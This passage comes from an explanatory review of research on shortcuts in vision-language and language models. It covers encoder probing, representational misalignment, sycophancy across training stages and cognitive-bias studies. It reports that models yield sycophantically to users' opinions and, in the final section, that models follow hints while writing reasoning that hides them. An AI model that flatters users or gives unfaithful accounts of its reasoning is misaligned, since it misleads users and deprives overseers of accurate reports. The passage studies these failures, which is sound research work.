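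They also asked Vicuna the same questions without any picture. It got 11.6% right on dogs, where guessing would give 6.6%. LLaVA-1.5, which is built on Vicuna, got 19.9% with the picture. On common objects, Vicuna got 8.7% and LLaVA-1.5 got 90.2%. The questions therefore gave away little, and a tempting answer in the text can't explain the low scores on dogs.

### Left, right and the trouble with averages

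Spatial relations seem to reverse the pattern. The encoder probe got only about half of them right, while LLaVA-1.5's written answers were correct 63.0% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 74.0% with 13 billion. LLaVA-NeXT 7B did not show this reversal. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses spatial information. They point out that only 0.2% of the captions used to train it described spatial relations, compared with about 35% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples. Their conclusion is consistent with Tong and colleagues' 2024 argument that weak encoders hold these models back.

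However, the encoder must have kept far more information than the probe recovered. The test pictures were synthetic, with objects placed evenly in all positions, and Vicuna got 25.6% right without the picture, about the same as guessing. LLaVA-1.5 could therefore reach 74.0% only by using information from the encoder.

Averaging may explain the difference. Suppose a picture has two patches, and each patch's vector holds one number for content (cat = 1, dog = −1) and one for position (left = −1, right = 1).

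| Picture | Left patch | Right patch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat left, dog right | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Dog left, cat right | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The pictures have identical averages, so no probe given only the averages could tell which picture is which. The language model receives the two vectors separately, so it can work out which animal is on the left. An average would preserve the arrangement only if each vector also encoded a combination of content and position, such as their product.

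A failed probe on averaged vectors is therefore weak evidence that an encoder lacks information about arrangement. This limitation doesn't weaken the evidence from the successful probes on dog breeds. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) gives further evidence that the language model does some of the visual processing. In three models built on CLIP, the language model could largely compensate when image vectors carried less information about the rest of the picture.

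### Two representations that don't match

The encoder and the language model may each represent a concept well without the projection being able to connect the two. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, work out when a linear projection could do so. Let v_i be the encoder's vector for concept i and w_i the language model's. A linear map that sends every v_i to its w_i exists exactly when, for all numbers a_i,

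Σ a_i v_i = 0 implies Σ a_i w_i = 0.

For example, if the picture vector for a zebra equals the picture vector for a horse plus the one for stripes, the same must hold for the word vectors. Otherwise, a map that matched horses and stripes to the correct word vectors would match zebras to the wrong word vector.

The researchers tested a simpler kind of relation with 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". They represented each concept by a word or by the average of several photographs, calculated where the fourth concept should be, and checked whether the actual concept was among the ten nearest to that point. Every text model succeeded more than 75% of the time and every vision model less than 45%. Some of these concepts, such as countries, are hard to photograph, so the results may exaggerate the mismatch for ordinary objects.

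They also trained a complete model, a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose encoder had learned only from labelled ImageNet pictures. They removed a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, from the training examples that pair pictures with text. The encoder could already classify these objects, and the words for them were already in the language model's vocabulary. Yet the finished model mentioned the missing objects in only 21.5% of pictures that contained them, compared with 87.3% for a model trained on all the examples. In a much smaller captioning model, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%.

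This experiment shows that the failure can lie in the connection between two capable parts. It also makes the explanation for the dog breeds more plausible, since LLaVA had seen few examples that linked pictures of breeds to their names.

Gideoni and colleagues go further and predict that the mismatch will persist at any scale, because pictures and text contain different information. A caption that says "green", for example, omits the exact shade. But a vision-language model starts from the picture, which includes the shade, so this difference is not a barrier to going from pictures to text, the direction that matters here. Across 37 LLaVA models with different encoders, those with better-matched representations did better on four benchmarks of known visual failures, but the match had almost no correlation with performance on two reasoning benchmarks. The researchers have not shown that improving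 the match would fix the failures.

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found such a mismatch in counting. The directions that encoded the correct count differed substantially from those that encoded the model's answer. Strengthening the correct count's direction in the activations made the models more accurate, whereas doing the same with random directions made them less accurate. The correct count could therefore be decoded from the activations and could also affect the answer.

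Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, masked the input to highlight the regions that the models' deep layers were already attending to. This improved accuracy in four model families without retraining.

Vision-language models may find visual information easier to use when it has a name. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models do much better on visual comparisons when the pictured objects have names, even though probes find enough information to compare the nameless ones too. Teaching a model made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. The paper calls this a semantic shortcut, because the model can match two shapes by their labels without comparing how they look. Matching by label would fail whenever two things share a name but differ in the relevant detail. Models fine-tuned on the comparison itself did better than those that had learned names, so names were not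 the only way to succeed.

### Answers that stay the same

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested whether models use the part of a picture that a question is about. For each question, Zhang located the relevant region automatically, blurred it, and measured how far the model's prediction of the next token moved:

VSI = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / p_blur(t)).

Here p(t) and p_blur(t) are the probabilities of token t before and after the blur. Zhang counts a score below 0.05 as insensitive, so the probabilities can still change somewhat. For example, if the probability of "yes" fell from 90% to 80% and "no" made up the rest, the score would be 0.037 with natural logarithms.

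Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of cases were insensitive to changes to the region of the picture that the question was about. In a test of 200 cases with Qwen3-VL, only 6% were insensitive to blurring the whole picture. The model was using the picture, but often not the relevant region.

Zhang then took 83 insensitive cases and trained probes on each model's encoder to tell blurred pictures from sharp ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' most likely next token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the encoder's information does not reach the output. But the probes only had to detect blur, which is easier than recovering the answer because blur leaves traces such as missing sharp edges. A blurred object may also remain recognisable, in which case the answer should stay the same. This comparison is therefore weaker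 evidence than those of Fu and colleagues and Chandhok and colleagues, who read out the answer itself.

Insensitivity to the blur also doesn't always mean more errors. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 10.5% in the fifth of cases where the blur mattered least and zero in the fifth where it mattered most. On another, the error rate was 15% where the blur mattered least and 25% where it mattered most.

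*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that when the text and the general scene are usually enough to answer, such behaviour arises because training puts little pressure on a model to inspect local details or to keep using them until it answers.

### Questions that don't need the picture

Benchmarks can hide these failures if models can answer the questions without relying on the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision–Language Models See or Guess?*, report that models often answer by combining the question's phrasing with memorised knowledge, which inflates their scores. For example, a model asked for the colour of a banana will usually be right if it answers "yellow".

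*Seeing Is Not Reasoning* compared eight open models on nine benchmarks with and without the picture. In about a third of the model-benchmark pairs, the model did as well or better when a short caption replaced the picture. Larger models depended less on the picture. Because a caption still contains information from the picture, this shows that the questions needed little visual detail, but it doesn't show that the models could answer them with no visual information.

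In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that discarding many of the vectors representing an image barely lowered models' scores on a benchmark that tests whether they describe things that aren't in the image. This result is also ambiguous, because the discarded vectors may have been irrelevant to the questions, or the remaining ones may have held the same information.

### Ignoring the picture or relying on a cue

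A model that ignores a picture and a model that relies on the wrong part of it can give the same wrong answer. *Evidence-RL* (2026) distinguishes three sources for an answer: the visual evidence that supports it, irrelevant visual context, and expectations from language. Altering the whole picture can't show which of the first two a model used, because an answer based on either may change.

Suppose a picture shows someone holding an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the question is whether it is raining. The weather is the core feature and the umbrella is the cue. Three changes to the picture can show where a model's answer comes from:

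| What the answer depends on | Blank picture | Umbrella removed | Sunshine changed to rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather | May change | Same | Changes |
| The umbrella | May change | Changes | Same |
| The wording of the question, or a favourite letter | Same | Same | Same |

Only the middle row describes a visual shortcut. The last row can also involve a shortcut, if the model relies on a phrase in the question that usually goes with a certain answer. A general preference for the letter A isn't a shortcut, because it doesn't depend on any cue in the input. Fu and colleagues found mostly failures of this last kind.

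*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions. In some of these, two lines of equal length look unequal. Editing the picture so that the lines really are unequal changes the correct answer, but many models kept their original answer after edits like this. They may have recognised the illusion and recalled the usual answer, which would be a visual shortcut, or they may have answered from the question alone. Asking the same question with a blank or unrelated picture would help to distinguish these two explanations.

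Vision-language models' written answers can depend on the background, as encoders' classifications do. When Chandhok and colleagues replaced objects in photographs with silhouettes, InstructBLIP answered correctly 41.7% of the time with the original background and 19.4% with a white one. The model used the background when the object's details were missing, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would follow a misleading background when the object was clearly visible.

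When a picture and a text disagree, a vision-language model's choice also depends on how strong the evidence is on each side. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) predicted these choices with a two-parameter model that separates evidence strength from a bias towards text or images. Suppose the text gives 3 units of evidence for one answer and a blurry picture gives 1 unit for another. Even if the vision-language model weights pictures twice as heavily as text, the text's answer has more support, 3 to 2. A model can therefore follow a misleading caption without having a general preference for text.

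### SpuriVerse

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for visual shortcuts in general-purpose models. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In one, a model mistakes walking with ski poles for skiing.

For each type of misleading cue, the researchers used an image generator to make ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The question and the right answer stayed the same. They kept a type if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the cue than without it. This left 124 types, each with one real picture and ten generated ones that contain the cue.

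The paired pictures make this a test of shortcuts, because a model that ignored the picture would do equally well on both sets. But the selection rule is loose, because each set has only ten pictures. If a model had a 50% chance of being right on every picture, with or without the cue, a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction would occur 13% of the time. The researchers tested three models, so each case had three chances to produce such a gap. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have little real effect.

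All the models they tested did worse than guessing on the real pictures:

| Model | Real pictures with the cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
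| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |

Qwen-VL-Max had the best score among the closed models. GPT-4o was bound to score low on the real pictures, because they were chosen from its own errors. The other models' scores are more informative. Guessing without the picture would score about 40.7%, so lower scores mean that something was drawing the models towards wrong answers. On the real pictures, that could be the visual cue or a misleading expectation created by the question. The comparison with ordinary questions doesn't settle this, since those questions also differ in difficulty. The scores also don't show which part of a model is responsible. The encoder may represent the ski poles more strongly than the person's movements, or the language model may link ski poles too closely to skiing.

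In this experiment, telling models to look out for misleading features raised GPT-4o's score on the real pictures from 16.1% to 41.9% and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's from 37.9% to 51.6%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score to 25.0% but left Qwen's unchanged.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained the same Qwen model on some types of cue and tested it on others. Training on the real pictures raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 45.6%, and training on the generated pictures, of which there are ten times as many, raised it to 78.4%. Because the test cues were new, the model can't have improved just by memorising which objects to ignore.

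The fine-tuned model may have learned to attend more to the whole scene, as Yang and colleagues suggest. But the cue never pointed to the right answer in these training pictures, so the model could also have learned to reject whichever answer seemed most obvious. That rule would work on new misleading cues and fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had been relying on shortcuts for some of its correct answers, but a rule of rejecting obvious answers would produce the same loss. Testing the fine-tuned model on pictures where the cue points to the right answer would help distinguish these explanations.

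## Do shortcuts come from pretraining or from later training?

Fine-tuning on SpuriVerse changed how a vision-language model responded to misleading cues, but this doesn't show when the model learned to follow them. The most direct test is to repeat pretraining with different data, as Stojnić and colleagues did with vision encoders. That usually costs too much for large language models, so researchers vary only the training that follows pretraining, or compare models before and after that later training.

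In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) concluded that a model's biases are shaped mainly by pretraining. But in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that they are shaped largely by later training. Both can be right, because the two studies measured different things.

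### Bias before and after instruction tuning

The 2025 study followed up a puzzle from *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which tested language models for cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement known from human psychology. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. An example is the argument that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, because the transparent gems might all be other kinds of gem. A model with belief bias tends to judge the argument by the cue, believability, rather than by the core feature, validity.

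The researchers compared these arguments with controls that had the same form but used made-up words such as "zint" and "thade". A model's bias score is the share of test questions on which it chooses the expected option, minus the same share for control questions. If the shares are 90% and 70%, the score is 0.20. They also tested the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that pays more on average.

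| Model family | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, before and after instruction tuning | 0.09, 0.17 | −0.03, 0.50 | 0.03, 0.39 |
| Mistral, before and after instruction tuning | 0.03, 0.29 | 0.01, 0.26 | 0.05, 0.31 |
| GPT-3, before and after instruction tuning | 0.00, 0.24 | 0.00, 0.19 | 0.04, 0.55 |
| GPT-3, after training on human feedback as well | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

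The scores rose in all three families, but a low score in a base model doesn't prove that it has no bias. In a test about choosing between products, the GPT-3 base model picked the last option almost every time, so little else in the question could affect its choice. The Mistral base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated questions that showed the format, so that bias must have been available after pretraining. The other base models' scores stayed low with such examples.

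The researchers also scored the models differently, comparing the probabilities of the possible answers for base models and using the text the model wrote for tuned models. They left open whether the biases came from pretraining, later training or both.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky introduced cross-tuning to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. The method takes two pretrained models and trains each on the instruction data originally used for the other. They chose OLMo-7B, whose instruction data was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5-11B, whose data was Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. They trained each model on each dataset three times, which gave 12 tuned models. Each of the three runs used a different random seed, which determines chance details of training such as the order of the examples.

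They measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, they asked a model what share of a company's equipment to allocate to a purpose, with and without first asking whether the share should be more than 74%. The model's score is positive if the 74% question makes it choose a higher share. Not all the biases are shortcuts in the strict sense, because many of the questions have no right answer.

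Each model's 32 scores form its bias vector. If pretraining determines the pattern, vectors from the same pretrained model should lie close together, whichever instruction data it used. The silhouette score measures this. For each model it is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other models in its group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. The scores are then averaged. A score of 1 means that each group is a single point, 0 means that the groups are no closer within than between, and a negative score means that models tend to be closer to the other group.

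| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 separate scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping models by their pretrained model separates their biases better than grouping them by instruction data, but the groups overlap heavily. On the 32 biases, the average distance between two models was 1.18 if they shared a pretrained model and 1.33 if they did not, a difference of about 12%. The average was 1.24 if they shared instruction data and 1.28 if they did not.

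Random variation may explain much of the overlap. Across three seeds, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Noise like this lowers the silhouette for any grouping, so 0.104 shows only that one grouping fits better than another, not how much of a model's bias comes from pretraining.

The pretrained models also differ in size and architecture, so the grouping can't isolate the effect of the pretraining data. To save computing power, the researchers fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Their T5 models trained on Flan averaged 0.10 for belief bias on valid arguments, compared with 0.50 for the original Flan-T5. The lighter training may therefore have preserved more of the pretrained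 models' behaviour.

A replication avoided this problem by using six fully fine-tuned models released by other developers. Three started from Llama 2 7B and three from Mistral 7B, and each was fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. On the separate scenario scores, grouping the models by pretrained model gave 0.096, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.014.

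This agrees with the main result but adds limited evidence. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best grouping would occur by chance one time in ten. One developer also released all three Mistral models and none of the Llama models, so differences between developers' training methods could look like differences in pretraining.

### Comparing tuned models with their own base models

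Gupta and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used seven cues that point to a particular answer on a multiple-choice question:

- a user's suggested answer
- a plausible but irrelevant argument for a wrong answer
- a true but irrelevant fact that points to a wrong answer
- worked examples with wrong labels
- worked examples in which the word "squares" goes with a certain answer
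- worked examples that encourage judging a decision by its outcome
- a fake earlier turn in which the model has already given the answer

The model had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. Each prompt with a cue was paired with the same prompt without it. If the right answer is A and the cue points to C, the pair counts as flipped when the model answers A without the cue and C with it, and as resisted when the model answers A both times. The researchers dropped pairs in which the cue pointed to the right answer or the model was wrong without the cue.

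They reported that four of the five base models flipped on only 0.2% to 3.9% as many pairs as their tuned versions. Llama's base model had 11 flipped pairs, for example, against about 5,950 after tuning. But base models answered fewer questions correctly in this format, so they had fewer chances to flip. The totals in the paper's appendix make it possible to calculate rates:

| Family | Base model, flipped out of flipped and resisted | Rate | Tuned model, flipped out of flipped and resisted | Rate |
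|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 3,173 | 0.3% | 5,953 of 12,686 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 of 3,987 | 1.6% | 5,222 of 16,458 | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 of 1,437 | 6.6% | 5,626 of 11,290 | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 of 3,707 | 7.6% | 7,146 of 11,046 | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 of 10,248 | 54% | 3,677 of 15,583 | 24% |

The raw counts therefore exaggerate the difference. Mistral's base model had 1.7% as many flips as its tuned version, but its flip rate was about an eighth as high. Even so, the smaller denominators can't explain the large increases in four families.

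A preference for certain letters might explain part of the base models' flip rates. Suppose a base model always answers A. When the correct answer is A and the cue points to C, the model is right both with and without the cue. The pair counts as resisted, although the model has used neither the question nor the cue. The GPT-3 base model's preference for the last option shows that base models can have such a preference. Gupta and colleagues checked whether letters distorted the cue directions they found in tuned models, but not whether they affected the base models' flip rates.

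The results for irrelevant arguments show another problem with the format. The OLMo base model produced no usable pairs for this cue, and the Llama and Mistral base models produced only 41 and 31, none of which flipped. The Gemma base model produced 66, of which 26 (39%) flipped, not far below the tuned Gemma's 47%. Although Gemma's overall rate is low, its base model often followed this cue when it gave a usable answer.

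Qwen is a larger exception, since its base model flipped more often than its tuned version. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. This may have given the base model tendencies that other models develop later, though Gupta and colleagues couldn't test that explanation. Because pretraining data can be made this way, a base model isn't always free of the influence of instruction tuning.

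### Probing a base model with the tuned model's labels

A base model might encode susceptibility to a cue without acting on it. An ordinary probe can't test this when the base model has almost no flipped examples to learn from. Gupta and colleagues therefore borrowed the labels from the tuned model:

1. Find the prompts on which the tuned model flipped and those on which it resisted.
2. Run the base model on the same prompts and record its activations.
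3. Compute the difference-of-means direction between the two groups in the base model's activations.
4. Test how well this direction separates flipped from resisted prompts in a dataset not used to compute it.
5. Repeat the test on the twin prompts without the cue.

The last step controls for the questions themselves. If the tuned model flips mainly on hard questions, the base model's activations might separate the groups by difficulty. Subtracting the AUROC without the cue from the AUROC with it gives the part of the separation that is specific to the cue.

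This gap was −0.03 for Qwen and between +0.01 and +0.09 for the other four families, though Mistral's was indistinguishable from zero. In the tuned models, the corresponding directions scored 0.20 to 0.31 above random directions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning makes the signal three to five times stronger.

That ratio compares two different quantities, because the figure for tuned models doesn't subtract the effect of the questions. A fairer comparison uses the AUROC itself, averaged over the four families:

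| Cue | Base model, without the cue | Base model, with the cue | Tuned model, with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

Much of the signal for a suggested answer was already present after pretraining. The other cues had almost no signal at that point, so the evidence for a change during later training is stronger for those cues.

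A low AUROC does not settle whether the base model is susceptible. The labels mark the questions on which the tuned model flipped, and a base model could follow the same cue on different questions. The probe would then score low because the labels don't match the base model's flips.

### Do different cues use the same direction?

In the tuned models, Gupta and colleagues computed a direction for each cue from the model's own flipped and resisted prompts. The directions worked on new datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model. In every family, the signal was strongest between 55% and 74% of the way through the layers.

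They then subtracted these directions from the activations at the position where the model answers. They chose the strength of the subtraction for each model so that at least 90% of its resisted answers stayed correct. The subtraction restored the right answer in 7.4% of flipped cases for Llama and up to 20.1% for Qwen, while random directions restored less than 5%. The directions affect the answers, but at this strength most flipped answers remained wrong.

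Similar behaviour didn't always mean a similar direction. A suggested answer and a fake earlier answer both give the model a letter to agree with, but the cosine similarity between their directions ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma. In Qwen, four of the cues (suggested answers, irrelevant facts, wrongly labelled examples and the "squares" examples) had much closer directions, with similarities of 0.72 to 0.85 with one another, but Llama had no such cluster.

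The directions still overlap in their effects. With a stronger push in Llama, the direction for the right cue restored 29.2% of flipped answers, while directions for other cues restored an average of 21.9% and a random direction restored 0.8%. A model may therefore follow different cues through partly shared mechanisms, even when the directions look quite different.

### How both studies can be right

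Cross-tuning compares tuned models with one another, while Gupta and colleagues compare each tuned model with its own base. A simple example shows why these can give different answers. Suppose two pretrained models, A and B, have no bias at first, and each then trains on dataset X or dataset Y:

| Model | Score for bias 1 | Score for bias 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, before tuning | 0 | 0 |
| A, after tuning on X or Y | 0.5 | 0.3 |
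| B, before tuning | 0 | 0 |
| B, after tuning on X or Y | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Grouping the four tuned models by pretrained model gives a perfect silhouette score of 1, and grouping them by dataset gives −0.5. Pretraining therefore explains the differences between the tuned models. But none of the bias was present before tuning, so tuning explains why the models are biased at all. Cross-tuning can't detect an effect that both datasets share, because adding the same amount to every tuned model's score would leave the silhouettes unchanged.

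The cross-tuning results include a similar real case. On valid arguments, the OLMo and T5 base models had belief bias scores near zero (0.04 and −0.03). After tuning, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever dataset they were tuned on. The bias appeared only with later training, but its direction depended on the pretrained model.

The behaviours also differ. Gupta and colleagues' cues point to a specific wrong answer, and several imitate something a user or the model has said, which instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to. Many of the 32 cognitive biases depend on how a scenario describes a choice, which a model may learn from ordinary text. Repeating the cross-tuning experiment with the suggested-answer test, and including the base models, would separate these explanations from the effect of the different methods.

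### How often a model yields, and on which questions

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked sycophancy through training. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user or tell them what they want to hear. It is a shortcut when a model uses the user's opinion in place of evidence about the right answer. They tested 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) along 30 paths from a base model to a released one.

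Each test began with a short account of something the narrator had done. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then stated the opposite opinion, and the model gave a second verdict. They measured yielding as

P(change after the opposing opinion) − P(change after a neutral remark).

The neutral remark matters because models also change their answers without pressure. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B changed its answer after the neutral remark with an average probability of 0.46.

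Most of the models already yielded to shortcuts before their later training began, but their scores rose at different stages. OLMo-3 7B's score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps late in pretraining, when its data began to include material containing instructions. Apertus 8B's score stayed low throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Across 29 paths from base to released model, the score typically changed by 0.11, rising in some cases and falling in others.

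The pattern of which questions a model yielded on most developed differently. Huang and Cai tested whether an earlier checkpoint's pattern could help predict the released model's, beyond what its answers without pressure could predict. A score of 0 means the checkpoint's pattern adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means it removes all the remaining error. On the moral questions, the base models of six released models scored at most 0.15. Other models tuned from the same base scored at most 0.44. The released models' own checkpoints after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, scored 0.85 to 0.98.

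In one account, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the opposing opinion was stated, the chance that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's own instruction-tuned model, which has the same Llama 3.1 8B base, the chance rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

This supports the concern about borrowed labels. A base model can yield often but on different questions from its tuned version, and a probe trained on the tuned version's labels would miss that.

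It seems harder to reconcile with cross-tuning, in which models from the same base had more similar patterns even across separate scenarios. But Huang and Cai first removed the part of each model's pattern that its answers without pressure could predict. For moral questions, those answers typically explained 71% of the variation in how strongly a model responded to the user's opinion. Models with the same base may share that part of the pattern, which cross-tuning doesn't remove.

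### Imitation or preference training?

Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference training, because people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) using SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released checkpoints from each training stage. The table gives the range of sycophancy scores across the three models.

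| Behaviour | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a right answer when the user objects | 59.0% to 78.4% | 50.9% to 60.5% | 45.1% to 63.8% | 42.6% to 67.9% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71.4% to 72.1% | 79.6% to 91.8% | 81.8% to 92.0% | 91.7% to 93.5% |
| Validating or flattering the user when giving advice | 41.2% to 52.9% | 74.5% to 83.9% | 73.7% to 87.9% | 74.0% to 86.8% |

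Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. For opinions and advice, most of the increase usually came earlier, but OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most in a final stage of reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues also found that the largest change in OLMo 2 came at supervised fine-tuning. The model's flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after fine-tuning, when the cue directions were already close to those in the final model.

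The top row is the closest to a shortcut test because its questions have right answers, and supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores there. Whether a base model looks susceptible depends heavily on the test. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, flipped on 0.3% of pairs in Gupta and colleagues' test but scored 59.0% here. Unlike in that test, the model here writes full answers and faces up to four increasingly forceful objections, with no neutral remark to show how often its answer would have changed anyway.

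*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a larger effect from preference training. The rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B more than doubled during this stage, whereas Yang and colleagues found that their three measures rose by only 2 to 4 points in the same model. The paper also reports an experiment in which 15 models learned from different pairs of teacher models, one supplying the preferred responses and the other the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first teacher was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to become. Preference training can therefore add sycophancy, even if it often adds little on other tests.

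The training stages can also influence each other indirectly. Yang and colleagues note that much of the data for supervised fine-tuning was written by other language models that had already been through preference training. A model trained on that data could pick up the effects of human preferences by imitating those models.

### Correlations that fine-tuning leaves in place

Some shortcuts depend on facts about the world that a model could have learned from almost any large text corpus. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) tested for these shortcuts with PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from stated rules. They used puzzles whose rules match common knowledge, versions with the names swapped so that the rules conflict with it, and versions with meaningless names. The logic is the same in all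 three, so a model that follows the rules should do equally well on each.

The table shows accuracy when the models answered without written reasoning. Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 90% of the available examples.

| Model | Familiar facts | Swapped names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.5% | 61.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 67.0% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 58.0% | 77.3% |
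| Qwen2.5-3B, causality-aware post-training | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.5% |

In causality-aware post-training, GPT-4o-mini replaces the names in each puzzle with symbols, which then become random capital letters. Qwen trains on these puzzles, so familiar facts no longer help it. The test puzzles also use random letters, so Qwen never sees the names during the test. The improvement therefore shows that the names were the cue for the shortcut, but not that Qwen lost its associations with them.

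Gui and Ji attribute the shortcut to pretraining. That is plausible for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, since the swapped puzzles contradict general knowledge, but both models also went through later training. For Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning may have strengthened the shortcut, because all the training puzzles agreed with familiar facts. Qwen's accuracy on swapped names was 61.5% after training on 100 examples and 58.0% after training on 90% of the data. Testing the base model on the same puzzles would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

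*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports evidence that biases in OLMo-3-7B come from both pretraining and later training. The overall proportion of biased responses rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Biases that persisted when the researchers reframed the question were more likely to favour the answer the base model already preferred, while those that disappeared more often reflected changes made during fine-tuning.

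## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

Models often follow a hint and then write reasoning that doesn't mention it. In a 2023 study that Young reviews, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. These features changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. The acknowledgement rates given earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (25%) and DeepSeek-R1 (39%) come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. According to Young, they also found that reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the hint. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more, the models mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

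How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. The 12 models Young tested acknowledged a user's suggested answer in 53.9% of the cases where it had changed their own. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash mentioned hints written as equations far more often than bare answers, perhaps because a model has to work through an equation to use it.

Models can also write misleading reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro salt flat and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs. In one run, it correctly reasoned that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the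 salt flat is in Argentina. But it also said no to the second question in 126 of 200 runs, once arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

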